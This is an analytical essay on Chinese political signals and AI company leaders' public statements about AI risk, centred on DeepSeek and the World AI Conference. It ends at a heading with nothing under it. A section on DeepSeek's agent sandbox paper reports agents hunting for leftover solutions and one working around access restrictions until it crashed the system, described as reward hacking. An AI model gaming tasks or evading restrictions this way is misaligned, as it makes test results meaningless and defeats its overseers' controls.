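DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the model could match OpenAI's o1, and Liang left straight after the release for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang was holding a symposium there on the government's annual work report. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The others included bankers, the Party secretary of Zhejiang University and a world champion gymnast. Officials must have invited Liang before R1 came out, so the invitation was not a response to the model's success abroad.

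Liang declined an invitation to the Paris summit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*.

The official record of the February meeting is the readout in Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended: Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang and Wang Huning, who presided. Six entrepreneurs spoke before Xi did:

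- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the New Hope Group
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of Unitree Robotics
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi

None of them ran a company known mainly for language models. Xinhua does not mention Liang. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* relies on Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, which named Liang and Tencent's Pony Ma among the guests. Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* cites the same account to report that Alibaba's Jack Ma was present. So Liang attended, but there is no public record of him speaking.

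### What Xi promised and what he left out

Xi told the entrepreneurs that the Party's basic policies on private business "cannot and will not be changed". He promised equal access to resources and markets, easier financing, and help collecting overdue payments. He also promised action against arbitrary charges, fines, inspections and seizures, which probably mattered most to founders who remembered the crackdown on technology companies. But he added that no company would escape punishment for breaking the law.

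The published Chinese text of Xi's speech, which the newsletter Sinocism reprints with a translation, contains neither the term for artificial intelligence nor the word *anquan*. "Risk" appears only once, in a passage on company management, where Xi asks businesses to supervise themselves better and improve their risk prevention.

On the public evidence, the symposium was a signal about the security of private business and gave no guidance on AI safety. Readouts are selective, so somebody may have raised AI risk in the room, but an executive who was not there could have learned nothing from that.

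### More confidence, or more to lose

One argument is that the meeting made founders feel freer to speak, after they had learned in the years following 2020 that prominence could get them into trouble. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) interprets the meeting as a strong signal meant to restore confidence, and notes that more technology entrepreneurs attended than in 2018. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes that observers took Jack Ma's attendance as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation to support. After seeing Ma meet Xi again, other founders might reasonably have concluded that the authorities were less likely to punish them for an awkward remark. Some might then have talked more freely about many subjects, including their worries about their own models.

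The meeting may have made founders feel much safer about their companies without making them feel any freer to say that their products could do great harm. Xi promised them fairer treatment by tax collectors, inspectors and debtors, but he did not invite criticism. He asked them to bring their thinking into line with the Central Committee's view that the economy's difficulties were local, temporary and solvable, and to see "the bright future". A founder who followed this advice would have sounded optimistic.

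The opposite argument is that success made a careless remark riskier for DeepSeek. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reports that the government promoted the company as a symbol of national technological strength. When DeepSeek announced a version of its model for Chinese-made chips in August 2025, local semiconductor shares jumped. Local governments had also begun to build its models into their systems, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. If Liang had warned that such models might escape human control, he would have been talking about a product officials used and were proud of, and foreign critics would have quoted him.

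Official policy could also have turned against a successful company. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy cycles between growth and control, depending on how the country views its technology and economy. R1 gave reason for confidence in the technology, but the symposium was a response to a lack of confidence in the economy, so a founder could not easily tell whether policy would next move towards growth or control.

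The two arguments lead to different expectations about Liang. If the meeting mainly gave entrepreneurs confidence, he should have spoken publicly more often after February 2025. If his company's new status mainly raised the stakes of speaking, he should have said less, or left the talking to people whose words carried less weight.

### Passports, investors and nine months of silence

Restrictions on DeepSeek became public within a month of the symposium. In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that executives had barred some research staff from traveling abroad freely. Two other people told the outlet that Zhejiang's provincial government was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

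Accounts differ on who ordered the travel limits. Asia Business Daily attributes them to the Chinese government, although it also reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, took the passports. The Decoder says it is unclear who ordered them. It also summarises an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that these travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that foreign authorities might detain executives to gain leverage over China. These are all *anquan* concerns in the security official's sense of the word, and none is about a dangerous model.

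The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg's report that by May 2026 top researchers at other private AI companies also had to hand in their passports, on the grounds that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The article adds that it is hard to tell company policy from government guidance. These restrictions could discourage talk about risk even if nobody intends them to, because an engineer whose knowledge may count as a secret has reason to hesitate before describing a dangerous ability in public, whatever official texts say about safety.

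TMTPOST reports that after the symposium, DeepSeek skipped the major Chinese technology conferences and avoided interviews until November, though it kept releasing models. Thorbecke (2025) observes in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the company does not publish long policy manifestos or send executives to global summits. DeepSeek had signed the companies' safety pledge in December 2024 but was missing from the pledge's renewal in July 2025.

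This silence counts against the idea that the meeting gave Liang the confidence to speak, but it is only moderate evidence that the meeting silenced him. He had declined the Paris invitation before he met Xi. He was also silent on nearly everything, including his products, so he may simply dislike publicity, and there is no sign that he was avoiding AI risk in particular. DeepSeek had also said little about safety before 2025.

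Liang seems willing to talk at length in private. A Chinese transcript that circulated in 2026 is presented as a record of a four-hour closed meeting between him and investors, though neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In its opening passage, he tells them that the founding team acted out of great goodwill towards the world and wanted to do something useful for humanity, not to make as much money as possible. If the transcript is genuine, he has chosen to share his views on what AI is for with a small audience.

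### Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen

DeepSeek appeared in public again on 7 November 2025, on a panel of six well-known Hangzhou technology companies at the CAC's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The others were Unitree Robotics, the game developer Game Science, BrainCo, Deep Robotics and Many Core. Their founders came in person, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). DeepSeek sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher.

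The founders' attendance in Wuzhen weakens the argument that official favour keeps the heads of national champions from appearing at public events. Unitree's Wang Xingxing spoke in front of Xi at the February meeting and still appeared in Wuzhen. DeepSeek's position may have been more delicate than Unitree's, since language models produce political speech and robots mostly don't, but Liang's reserve explains his absence at least as well.

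Chen's warning came in answer to a question about DeepSeek's open-source approach and its part in the global development of AI. As TMTPOST reports, he divided the future into three periods:

| Period | What Chen expected |
|---|---|
| Near term | AI is a great help to people |
| Next 5 to 10 years | AI could begin to replace some of the work people do |
| Next 10 to 20 years | AI could take over most human work, and society would face a massive challenge |

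Chen said that in the last period technology companies would have to act as "defenders". DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* also reports a more specific demand, that companies publicly disclose which professions are likely to disappear. He was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society, according to Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) describes him as pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity, which makes his remark sound closer to a warning about extinction than it was. The harm he named was job loss, which belongs to the third level of corporate speech. The reports of the panel do not mention him discussing weapons or AI that people cannot control.

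Western commentators disagreed about whether Chen's warning took courage. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thought it did because, in her view, Beijing has spent years trying to suppress discussion of job losses. Gizmodo described the warning as close to "the literal party line" and mentioned Xi's recent call for a global body to govern AI. That call has little in common with Chen's forecast that most people will lose their work. Chen also gave the protective role to companies, whereas official texts usually give the leading role to the state.

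TC260's second safety framework better supports Gizmodo's suspicion, because it had mentioned the falling value of labour two months earlier. The subject had therefore already been raised in China with some official backing, and Chen may have known that. But his reported remarks don't echo the framework's wording, and he added his own timetable. American AI leaders had been making similar predictions, which he could easily have read.

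A researcher from the country's best-known AI company could evidently predict mass unemployment at a government conference and have Chinese media report it. TMTPOST, a Chinese technology outlet, put the warning in a headline and quoted the forecast at length, though much of the article is about DeepSeek's achievements and the company's value to the domestic chip industry. DIGITIMES, based in Taipei, also covered the warning, drawing on a report in the mainland financial outlet STAR Market Daily.

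The conference's official readouts, by contrast, barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. AI Safety in China concludes that experts, and not yet top political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. This counts against the permission explanation, because Chen spoke at an event where the leadership had given no new cue on frontier risk. The invitation went to six companies, most of which do not build language models, so the organisers more likely wanted to show off Hangzhou's successes than to hear about AI's dangers. That makes it harder to argue that the CAC gave a cue simply by putting DeepSeek on the stage.

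Chen's remarks are even weaker evidence that the symposium was a cause. They came almost nine months later, from an employee rather than the founder. The permission explanation allows for delays, but if the signal had made founders confident, the founder himself should have made at least one statement.

### A blog post that stopped at the censor

The next known DeepSeek statement on where AI is heading was a much more personal one, which the researcher Liu Shengyu posted on his WeChat blog on 13 September 2026, a few days after the company released V4.1-Flash. Zhang (2026) translates and discusses the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, written for ChinaTalk.

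Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make models run quickly on chips. He expected AI to match or surpass him at this within six months to a year, and this grieved him. He kept working because if he slowed down, other companies would still build the models that ended his career. He saw two possible futures for society. In one, which he called communism, AI frees people from scarcity and living standards rise. In the other, named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies hold most of the resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI.

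He broke off his description of the first future with an aside: "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He may have been partly joking, but he was describing communism at that point rather than a dangerous machine. The rest of the post, which covers inequality, lost careers and a race nobody can leave, appeared in full. This writer, at least, seemed to think the censors were more likely to object to political theory than to a discussion of the harm AI might do.

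Much of the post attacks Anthropic. Liu Shengyu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. She also reports that the post was still online five days later, that Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered it sympathetically, and that DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Most online comments supported him. Some dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about major AI risks as tired alarmism.

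The post is therefore good evidence that a DeepSeek employee could be frank, but weaker evidence that he could be frank about anything. The worst future he describes is one in which American companies win, and his remedy is his employer's open-source policy. An equally gloomy post about DeepSeek's own models would be a better test of how freely he could speak. But he did admit that he and his colleagues were taking part in an arms race he called cruel, and neither the company nor the censors had objected by the time Zhang wrote.

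### The paper that calls agents untrustworthy

Six days after that post, Liang was listed as an author of a paper that came closer to the fourth level. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Each agent works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. The paper lists seven features of this work that the designers had to plan for, and the sixth is that "agent execution is untrustworthy".

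Most of the paper is about speed, memory and storage. One section deals with misbehaviour, of which Huang and colleagues give two kinds:

- **Getting answers in ways the task did not allow.** Agents searched the system's own files for leftover solutions, or looked for existing ones outside the permitted sources. After engineers restricted access, one agent tried to get around the restrictions and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.
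- **Damaging the environment.** Some agents crashed the machine through ordinary commands or mistakes, with no apparent intention to do harm.

The first kind matters beyond DeepSeek's machines, because a passing score may no longer prove that an agent did the task. The paper describes cases but does not say how often they happened. It also describes new controls on files and network access, but says no single mechanism will stop all such behaviour.

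Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, slightly overstates the case by treating the passage as a blunt warning from a company whose founder is a co-author. Computer engineers routinely treat code as untrusted until they have reason to rely on it, and the paper deals with keeping test results valid and machines stable. It does not argue that agents might one day escape human control. Still, an agent that works around a new restriction is a small example of the behaviour that worries people who fear loss of control, and DeepSeek did not have to publish it.

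On 14 September, TC260 released its third framework, which included cases of models that evaded their testers. DeepSeek submitted the paper on 19 September, according to Fan's *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* (2026). Five days is too short to write a paper with more than 130 authors in response, and the experience it reports goes back to earlier models. At most, the framework could have reassured someone who was deciding whether to leave the section in. Stronger agents better explain both texts, because companies that train agents on this scale run into the same problems whatever their government has said. The paper's vocabulary is international too. It cites a 2016 paper whose first author is Dario Amodei for reward hacking, the habit of scoring well without doing what the task intended.

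Chinese reporters discussed the agents' misbehaviour. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, a report for Yicai, picked out the section on it as an interesting part of the paper. Fan explained to general readers that agents now look for loopholes and "cheat". The paper's technical form probably made the subject easier to discuss. Thorbecke notes that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", and a list of faults and repairs is hard to dismiss in that way. This form also suited DeepSeek as it prepared to list its shares in Shanghai, because the company could present misbehaving agents to investors as a problem its engineers were already working on.

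Liang is listed as the last author, a position research groups often give their leader. This suggests that he was content for the section to appear, but not that he wrote it or would repeat it in a speech.

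## The April 2025 Politburo study session on AI

On 25 April 2025, about ten weeks after he met the entrepreneurs, Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on the development and supervision of AI. He said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, that the Chinese leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". This signal was more likely than most to make company leaders comfortable talking about danger, because it came from Xi himself and he was addressing the Party at home. But he spent most of his speech on chips, data and industry, and executives could just as easily follow that emphasis instead.

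### Why officials read the summary of a lecture

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, usually after one of its full meetings, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Before April 2025, it had devoted only one session to AI, in October 2018. ChinaTalk reports that each session lasts two hours, and that Hu Jintao introduced the format soon after becoming General Secretary in 2002 and used it to promote his own priorities.

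The Party publishes neither the lecture nor Xi's full remarks, so Xinhua's readout is one of the few sources for what Xi thinks about AI. Officials also have practical reasons to study readouts of Politburo sessions. For example, the Politburo held a session on the governance of military affairs in July 2023, and by the end of that year the leadership had removed nine generals.

The readout circulated well beyond the ministries. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) listed it third in the required political reading for all staff and students that May. The optional reading included an article by Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. He had once co-written a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, but this article was about seizing the technology's historic opportunity. Large Chinese companies also have Party committees, so many of their managers probably studied the readout.

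### How Xi divided his speech

Xinhua summarised Xi's speech in six paragraphs. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints the Chinese text beside a translation, and a count of the Chinese characters gives these approximate shares:

| Subject | What Xi called for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China's position | Face up to gaps in theory and core technology, improve regulation, keep the initiative in development and governance | 25% |
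| Self-reliance | Master high-end chips and basic software, use AI to change how scientists work | 15% |
| Industry and data | Let companies lead innovation, upgrade old industries, build computing infrastructure, share data | 16% |
| Policy support | Use tax, procurement, finance and intellectual property policy, train more people | 17% |
| Risk | Speed up laws and ethical rules, build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 13% |
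| International cooperation | Help developing countries, agree on global standards | 14% |

Development takes up a little over 70% of the speech and risk about an eighth. These shares are approximate because Xi mentions regulation in the first paragraph and opens the paragraph on risk with AI's "unprecedented" opportunities. Xinhua's headline leans further towards development. It mentions self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development but omits supervision, which was half of the session's official topic. China Daily's front-page story, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), ran under a subheading about first-mover advantage and a competitive edge.

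Xi also used "controllable" (可控) in two senses. In the paragraph on chips, he called for hardware and software that are "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控), which DigiChina's editor explains as free of problematic dependence on foreigners. In the paragraph on risk, he called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", the phrase from 2018. A company that promised controllable AI after the session could have been repeating either message.

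Several foreign specialists thought self-reliance was the main message. Paul Triolo read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls, and Sinocism took the session as more evidence that the two countries were building separate AI systems. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the session's emphasis on applications that China thinks it can win the competition by using AI widely, without racing to artificial general intelligence.

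### Two signals in February

The leadership had placed AI among public dangers twice in the last week of February, first in the revised National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued jointly. The plan lists AI safety last among the many things to monitor.

The plan doesn't mention AI again after that. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and social security incidents, and lists cyber and data incidents, but not AI incidents, under accidents. It makes the health commission responsible for health emergencies and the CAC, under its Party name, responsible for cyber, data and information security, but it doesn't assign AI to anyone. The CAC would probably take charge if a model caused serious damage online, but it is harder to guess who would respond if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

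Some of the plan's general rules would still suit an AI emergency. Officials must escalate quickly when an extreme event is unlikely but very dangerous, and an organisation involved in an incident must contain it at once and report it truthfully to the local authorities. That duty could cover an AI company, although the plan does not seem to have been written with AI companies in mind.

Three days later the Politburo held its session on public security. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), a translation of that readout, lists AI last among the fields where officials should prevent harm instead of reacting to it. Xi put political security first, including the security of the Party's ideology. He also asked for stronger "positive" publicity, stronger guidance of public opinion, and a rational and optimistic public mood.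 A founder who read the whole text would have learned that AI can endanger the public and that the leadership wanted people to stay calm, which gave little encouragement to talk about extinction.

The signals that followed were mixed. In March the government's annual work report mentioned large models but not AI safety, though the planning agency's report referred for the first time to building safety and ethics into AI research, as Concordia AI noted.

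### What was new in April

In April Xi asked for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Wagner and Zhou point out that this exact phrase was new, but that the emergency plan and a set of ethical guidelines from 2021 contain similar mechanisms. The plan has sections on monitoring, early warning and response, in the same order. The simplest reading is that Xi was applying China's usual procedures for floods and epidemics to AI.

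ChinaTalk suggests a source closer to the AI safety community, CnAISDA's Paris document, which called for early warning about catastrophic AI. The two origins are compatible, since Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who introduced CnAISDA in Paris, had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019.

Xi also called AI a potential "international public good". Scott Singer thinks he took the wording from international statements on AI safety, such as one that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk is more cautious about the connection. The scientists meant that making AI safe benefits everybody, while Xi meant that AI itself benefits everybody, in a passage about helping developing countries. He also said "international" where the scientists had said "global". If he did borrow the phrase, he changed its meaning, so it is poor evidence that foreign warnings had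 reached him.

The specialists disagreed about how much the session mattered for safety. Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulatory action soon. Wagner and Zhou thought it unusual for such a high-level text to devote a whole paragraph to safety, but doubted that this would speed up standards bodies that already had detailed plans. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck mostly by how little had changed since 2018. The published version of Xi's remarks does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence.

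Wagner and Zhou's doubts have held up better than Singer's forecast. The main text that followed that year was TC260's second safety framework, released in September. It was voluntary, and updating it was already part of the committee's routine.

Xi's failure to name a harm probably mattered more to executives than the word "unprecedented". His first known mention of losing control of AI came only in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC). In January 2026 he had raised loss of control for new technologies in general, at a session that CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) describes as being about future industries. In the spring of 2025, a chief executive could quote Xi on the size of the risks, but had to supply an example, and take responsibility for it, to say what they were.

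### Zheng Nanning's lecture and his later warning

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, gave the April lecture. In earlier years he had called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology had sometimes caused disasters for humanity. Such remarks are common among senior scientists. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an account of that July's WAIC, states that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI.

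He did so in a keynote at WAIC on 26 July, which had one slide on safety. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies and countries that hurry to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make their systems harder to explain. The most recent person to brief China's leaders on AI was therefore warning about loss of control, the fourth level of speech about risk.

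Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing, since a scientist rarely forms such a view in three months. But Xinhua reported only that he explained the topic and made suggestions for work. Party staff vet the lecture in advance, so they could have removed a passage on self-improving AI, or asked for one. Zheng could also have developed the argument after April, or chosen it for a conference where Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate best known for warning about AI, was also speaking. The speech makes it more likely that the leaders had heard about loss of control, but we can't tell from it what they heard or whether they believed it.

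The warning also reached fewer people than one might expect. In *WAIC2025*, a report for a Chinese electronics trade newspaper, Song and Chen (2025) described Zheng's four stages of AI, from expert systems with hand-written rules to future machines that pursue goals people give them, but left out his warning. Censorship probably wasn't the reason, because the same article reports Hinton's view that artificial general intelligence could get out of control and bring disaster. Perhaps the reporters thought Hinton had covered the subject.

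Zheng's behaviour fits the permission explanation fairly well, since he raised the risk of losing control of AI at a conference in China, before a largely Chinese audience, soon after Xi had called the risks unprecedented. However, as an academic he has more leeway than a chief executive, and he may have raised it because foreign guests were there.

### Which message companies repeated

Company statements from the three months or so after the session don't clearly show companies repeating Xi's message on self-reliance while ignoring the one on risk, a pattern that would count against the permission explanation. The known examples are too few to show how often companies repeated either message.

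The most detailed one is China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper on AI safety that the state-owned telecoms company published in July with Huawei, Baidu, 360 and others. Self-reliance is a clear theme. Unicom repeatedly describes its safety tools as the result of "independent innovation" (自主创新), an official phrase much older than the session, and Huawei describes a method for protecting models that relies on its own Ascend chips.

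The white paper, Unicom and 360 all describe risk in terms of compliance. The white paper is entirely about risk, mostly hacked servers, leaked data, false answers and output that violates official values. Unicom built a test set on the scale of a million items around the 31 risks in the filing standard. In 360's filter, a "red line" is a question that the chatbot must refuse to answer, whereas the scientists who drew up red lines for AI meant abilities such as self-replication.

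Two passages go a little further. The paper warns that AI agents make decisions unpredictably and may drift from their original goals, and it urges lawmakers to prepare for major safety problems that have not appeared yet. It also recommends a "risk early-warning system", which resembles Xi's phrase, but does not credit him. Its history of Chinese AI policy covers more than laws, including Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and Premier Li Qiang's 2024 visit to WAIC, but it ends in March 2025 and omits the April session. There was time to add the session, because the paper lists a technical standard from May elsewhere. These specialists apparently did not think they needed to cite it.

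The revised version of the companies' safety pledge, released at WAIC, contains more on risk than the original. Companies now promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess more carefully how people could abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the text does not define these risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. Companies also newly promise to join international discussions of AI safety, which matches Xi's paragraph on cooperation at least as closely as the other changes match his paragraph on risk. CAICT runs the pledge, so the new wording is not good evidence of what any executive wanted to say.

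Speeches and products at WAIC were mostly about what AI can do. MiniMax founder Yan Junjie talked about productivity and affordable access, according to Song and Chen. Xu Li asked in SenseTime's *A Decade of AI Evolution* (2025) where machines will learn once human knowledge is no longer enough. The shipping company COSCO showed a model that runs on Chinese chips. These examples fit Xi's call for self-reliance and applications, but companies would present similar things at a trade fair in any year.

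The clearest corporate statement about catastrophic risk came from Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. At a meeting in Shanghai on 22 to 25 July, he signed a declaration warning that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. The timing fits the explanation that Xi's remarks gave executives permission to speak about risk, but the setting does not. Chinese and Western scientists organised the meeting, the fourth in a series, and Zhipu's chief executive had signed the red lines at an earlier one in March 2024, a year before Xi called the risks unprecedented.

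Companies had also complained about recklessness before April. In its March magazine, the cybersecurity company Qianxin (2025) called the AI race crazy and wrote that some security mistakes can never be undone. It was worried mainly about data leaks, which it sells protection against.

Even a full count of company statements would need careful interpretation, because companies have more to gain from repeating Xi's message about self-reliance than his message about risk. Xi linked AI development to procurement, tax policy and finance, so a company that advertises its Chinese chips may win customers and subsidies. He offered no comparable incentive for describing how a model could do harm. Executives might therefore talk much more about self-reliance even if they felt entirely free to talk about risk.

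## The World AI Conference, 2023 to 2025, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, brings officials, scientists and company founders before the same largely Chinese audience, so it is a useful place to test the permission explanation. If official signals had made AI risk safer to discuss, current company leaders should have talked about it more in 2025 than in the previous two years. Warnings did become more prominent, but those on record came mostly from scientists, heads of think tanks and former company leaders.

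### More status for safety, but hardly more sessions

The figures for the programme come from Concordia AI, which takes part in the conference and counts its forums.

| Edition | Main signals by then | Most senior official | Safety on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The CAC's draft rules on generative AI | Nobody of the Premier's rank | No main forum or plenary about safety |
| 2024 | The final rules, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration | Premier Li Qiang | A main forum on global AI governance, and 15 forums on safety and governance |
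| 2025 | The Third Plenum decision, TC260's first framework, Xi's April remarks on "unprecedented" risks | Premier Li Qiang | The first plenary about safety, and 16 forums on safety and governance |

The leadership had supported the conference from the start. In his 2024 speech, Li recalled that Xi had sent a congratulatory letter to the first one in 2018, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). Xi did not attend in person until 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

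The 2024 conference opened on 4 July, eleven days before the Third Plenum, so the plenum, the highest-ranking signal of the period, falls between the second and third rows. Between those rows, the number of safety forums rose by one. A larger rise would have been likely if the plenum had encouraged people to discuss safety, although the count is rough. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reported only 10 forums on global governance and international collaboration in 2024.

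Safety's prominence at the conference changed more. In 2025, one of the two plenary sessions on the opening day covered safety. CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, ran the three-hour session. But its title, "Development and Safety", put development first, and Concordia AI found that speakers in the main forum had already given safety a lot of attention in 2024.

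The Premier's message barely changed. In 2024 Li said that AI raised new challenges in "law, security, employment and moral ethics" (Xinhua, 2024). An executive who wanted to talk about job losses could have quoted him. DeepSeek's Chen Deli talked about them 16 months later, without citing official statements. In 2025 Li said that AI's risks were attracting widespread attention and that humanity should always control AI. Concordia AI considered his main points very similar to those of 2024, though the government did not publish the full speech.

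Ministers may even have given safety less attention in 2025 than in 2024. At the 2024 conference, China held a roundtable with more than 30 countries that discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. The readout of the 2025 meeting focused more on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Science minister Yin Hejun named that gap and technological monopolies as major challenges.

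### Former executives spoke more freely

On 5 July 2024, ten days before the plenum began, Concordia AI hosted a forum in Shanghai on the most advanced AI. Its own account, Concordia AI (2024), shows that people could talk openly about catastrophe there by then. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president who was by then a dean at Tsinghua University, listed loss of control, misuse and the existential risks of artificial general intelligence. He wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety and security, while the legal scholar Ji Weidong wanted a third. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

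A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum and cited both the Bletchley Declaration and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Because the audience heard the foreign and domestic signals in the same speech, it is difficult to say which of them encouraged anyone.

The industry speakers at that forum were foreign. Irene Solaiman, who ran global policy at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, talked about openness and safety. Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Concordia AI's account mentions no serving executive of a Chinese developer among the speakers.

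In 2025 some of the warnings moved to the conference's most prominent stages. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists best known for warning about AI, gave keynotes in the main forum. Zheng Nanning also described there how self-improving AI could escape human control. Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, talked there with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Both thought China and the United States needed to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines, while Shum asked for joint basic research and regular talks on specific subjects.

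At the safety plenary, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning was franker than one would expect from CAICT's published tests or the companies' pledge.

The table sorts remarks by Chinese speakers according to the harm they named. It also includes the two company speeches from 2025 whose content is known.

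| Speaker | Job at the time | Year | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean at Tsinghua, formerly president of Baidu | 2024 | Misuse, loss of control, existential risk | Misuse and loss of control |
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2024 | Technical, ethical and misuse risks of artificial general intelligence | Misuse |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2024 | Social risks, malicious use, possible loss of control | Social harm, misuse and loss of control |
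| Yu Xiaohui | President of CAICT | 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Misuse |
| Harry Shum | Formerly an executive at Microsoft | 2025 | Cooperation to keep AI under human control | Loss of control, without a described harm |
| Yan Junjie | Founder of MiniMax | 2025 | Productivity and affordable access | None |
| Xu Li | Head of SenseTime | 2025 | Where machines will learn once human knowledge runs short | None |

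Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, was a dean when he told a domestic audience that AI might threaten human existence, so at least some people with a corporate past could raise the subject. A serving president of Baidu would have had to consider regulators, investors and customers before saying the same thing, whether or not the Party had approved the subject.

Invitations also explain part of the pattern. Concordia AI works on AI safety and invited people who study it. CnAISDA, which organised the 2025 plenary, has no companies among its known founders. A founder had an obvious reason to spend 15 minutes on a product, because the conference was also a trade fair. The Shanghai government reported agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan, about $5.5 billion, from the 2024 conference.

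Informal conversations were no more pessimistic. In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Catherine Thorbecke describes walking through the halls in 2025 and hearing people debate how hundreds of companies' AI agents would work together, which models suited developers best, and whether humanoid robots were tools or companions.

Executives may still have spoken about risk. Science and Technology Daily (2024) reported that both prominent scholars and entrepreneurs offered views on AI ethics and safety at the 2024 conference. WAIC 2025 had more than 100 smaller forums, and a chief executive could easily have mentioned misuse in one of them without attracting attention. But Concordia AI picked out speakers in the main forum because they had not been vocal on AI safety before, so a founder who raised loss of control there for the first time would have been an obvious choice. It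 chose a retired Microsoft executive and a computer scientist, which is modest evidence that no Chinese founder did this in the main forum.

The 2023 edition is harder to use as a baseline. It took place before Xi's Initiative and the Bletchley summit, and no major Chinese company is known to have published a report on the safety of advanced models by then. Evidence that an executive warned of catastrophe on stage that July would count strongly against the permission explanation, because none of the top-level signals existed yet. Concordia AI's comparison of the forums does not go back that far, so the known evidence supports a two-year comparison better than a three-year trend.

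### An Action Plan with thirteen proposals

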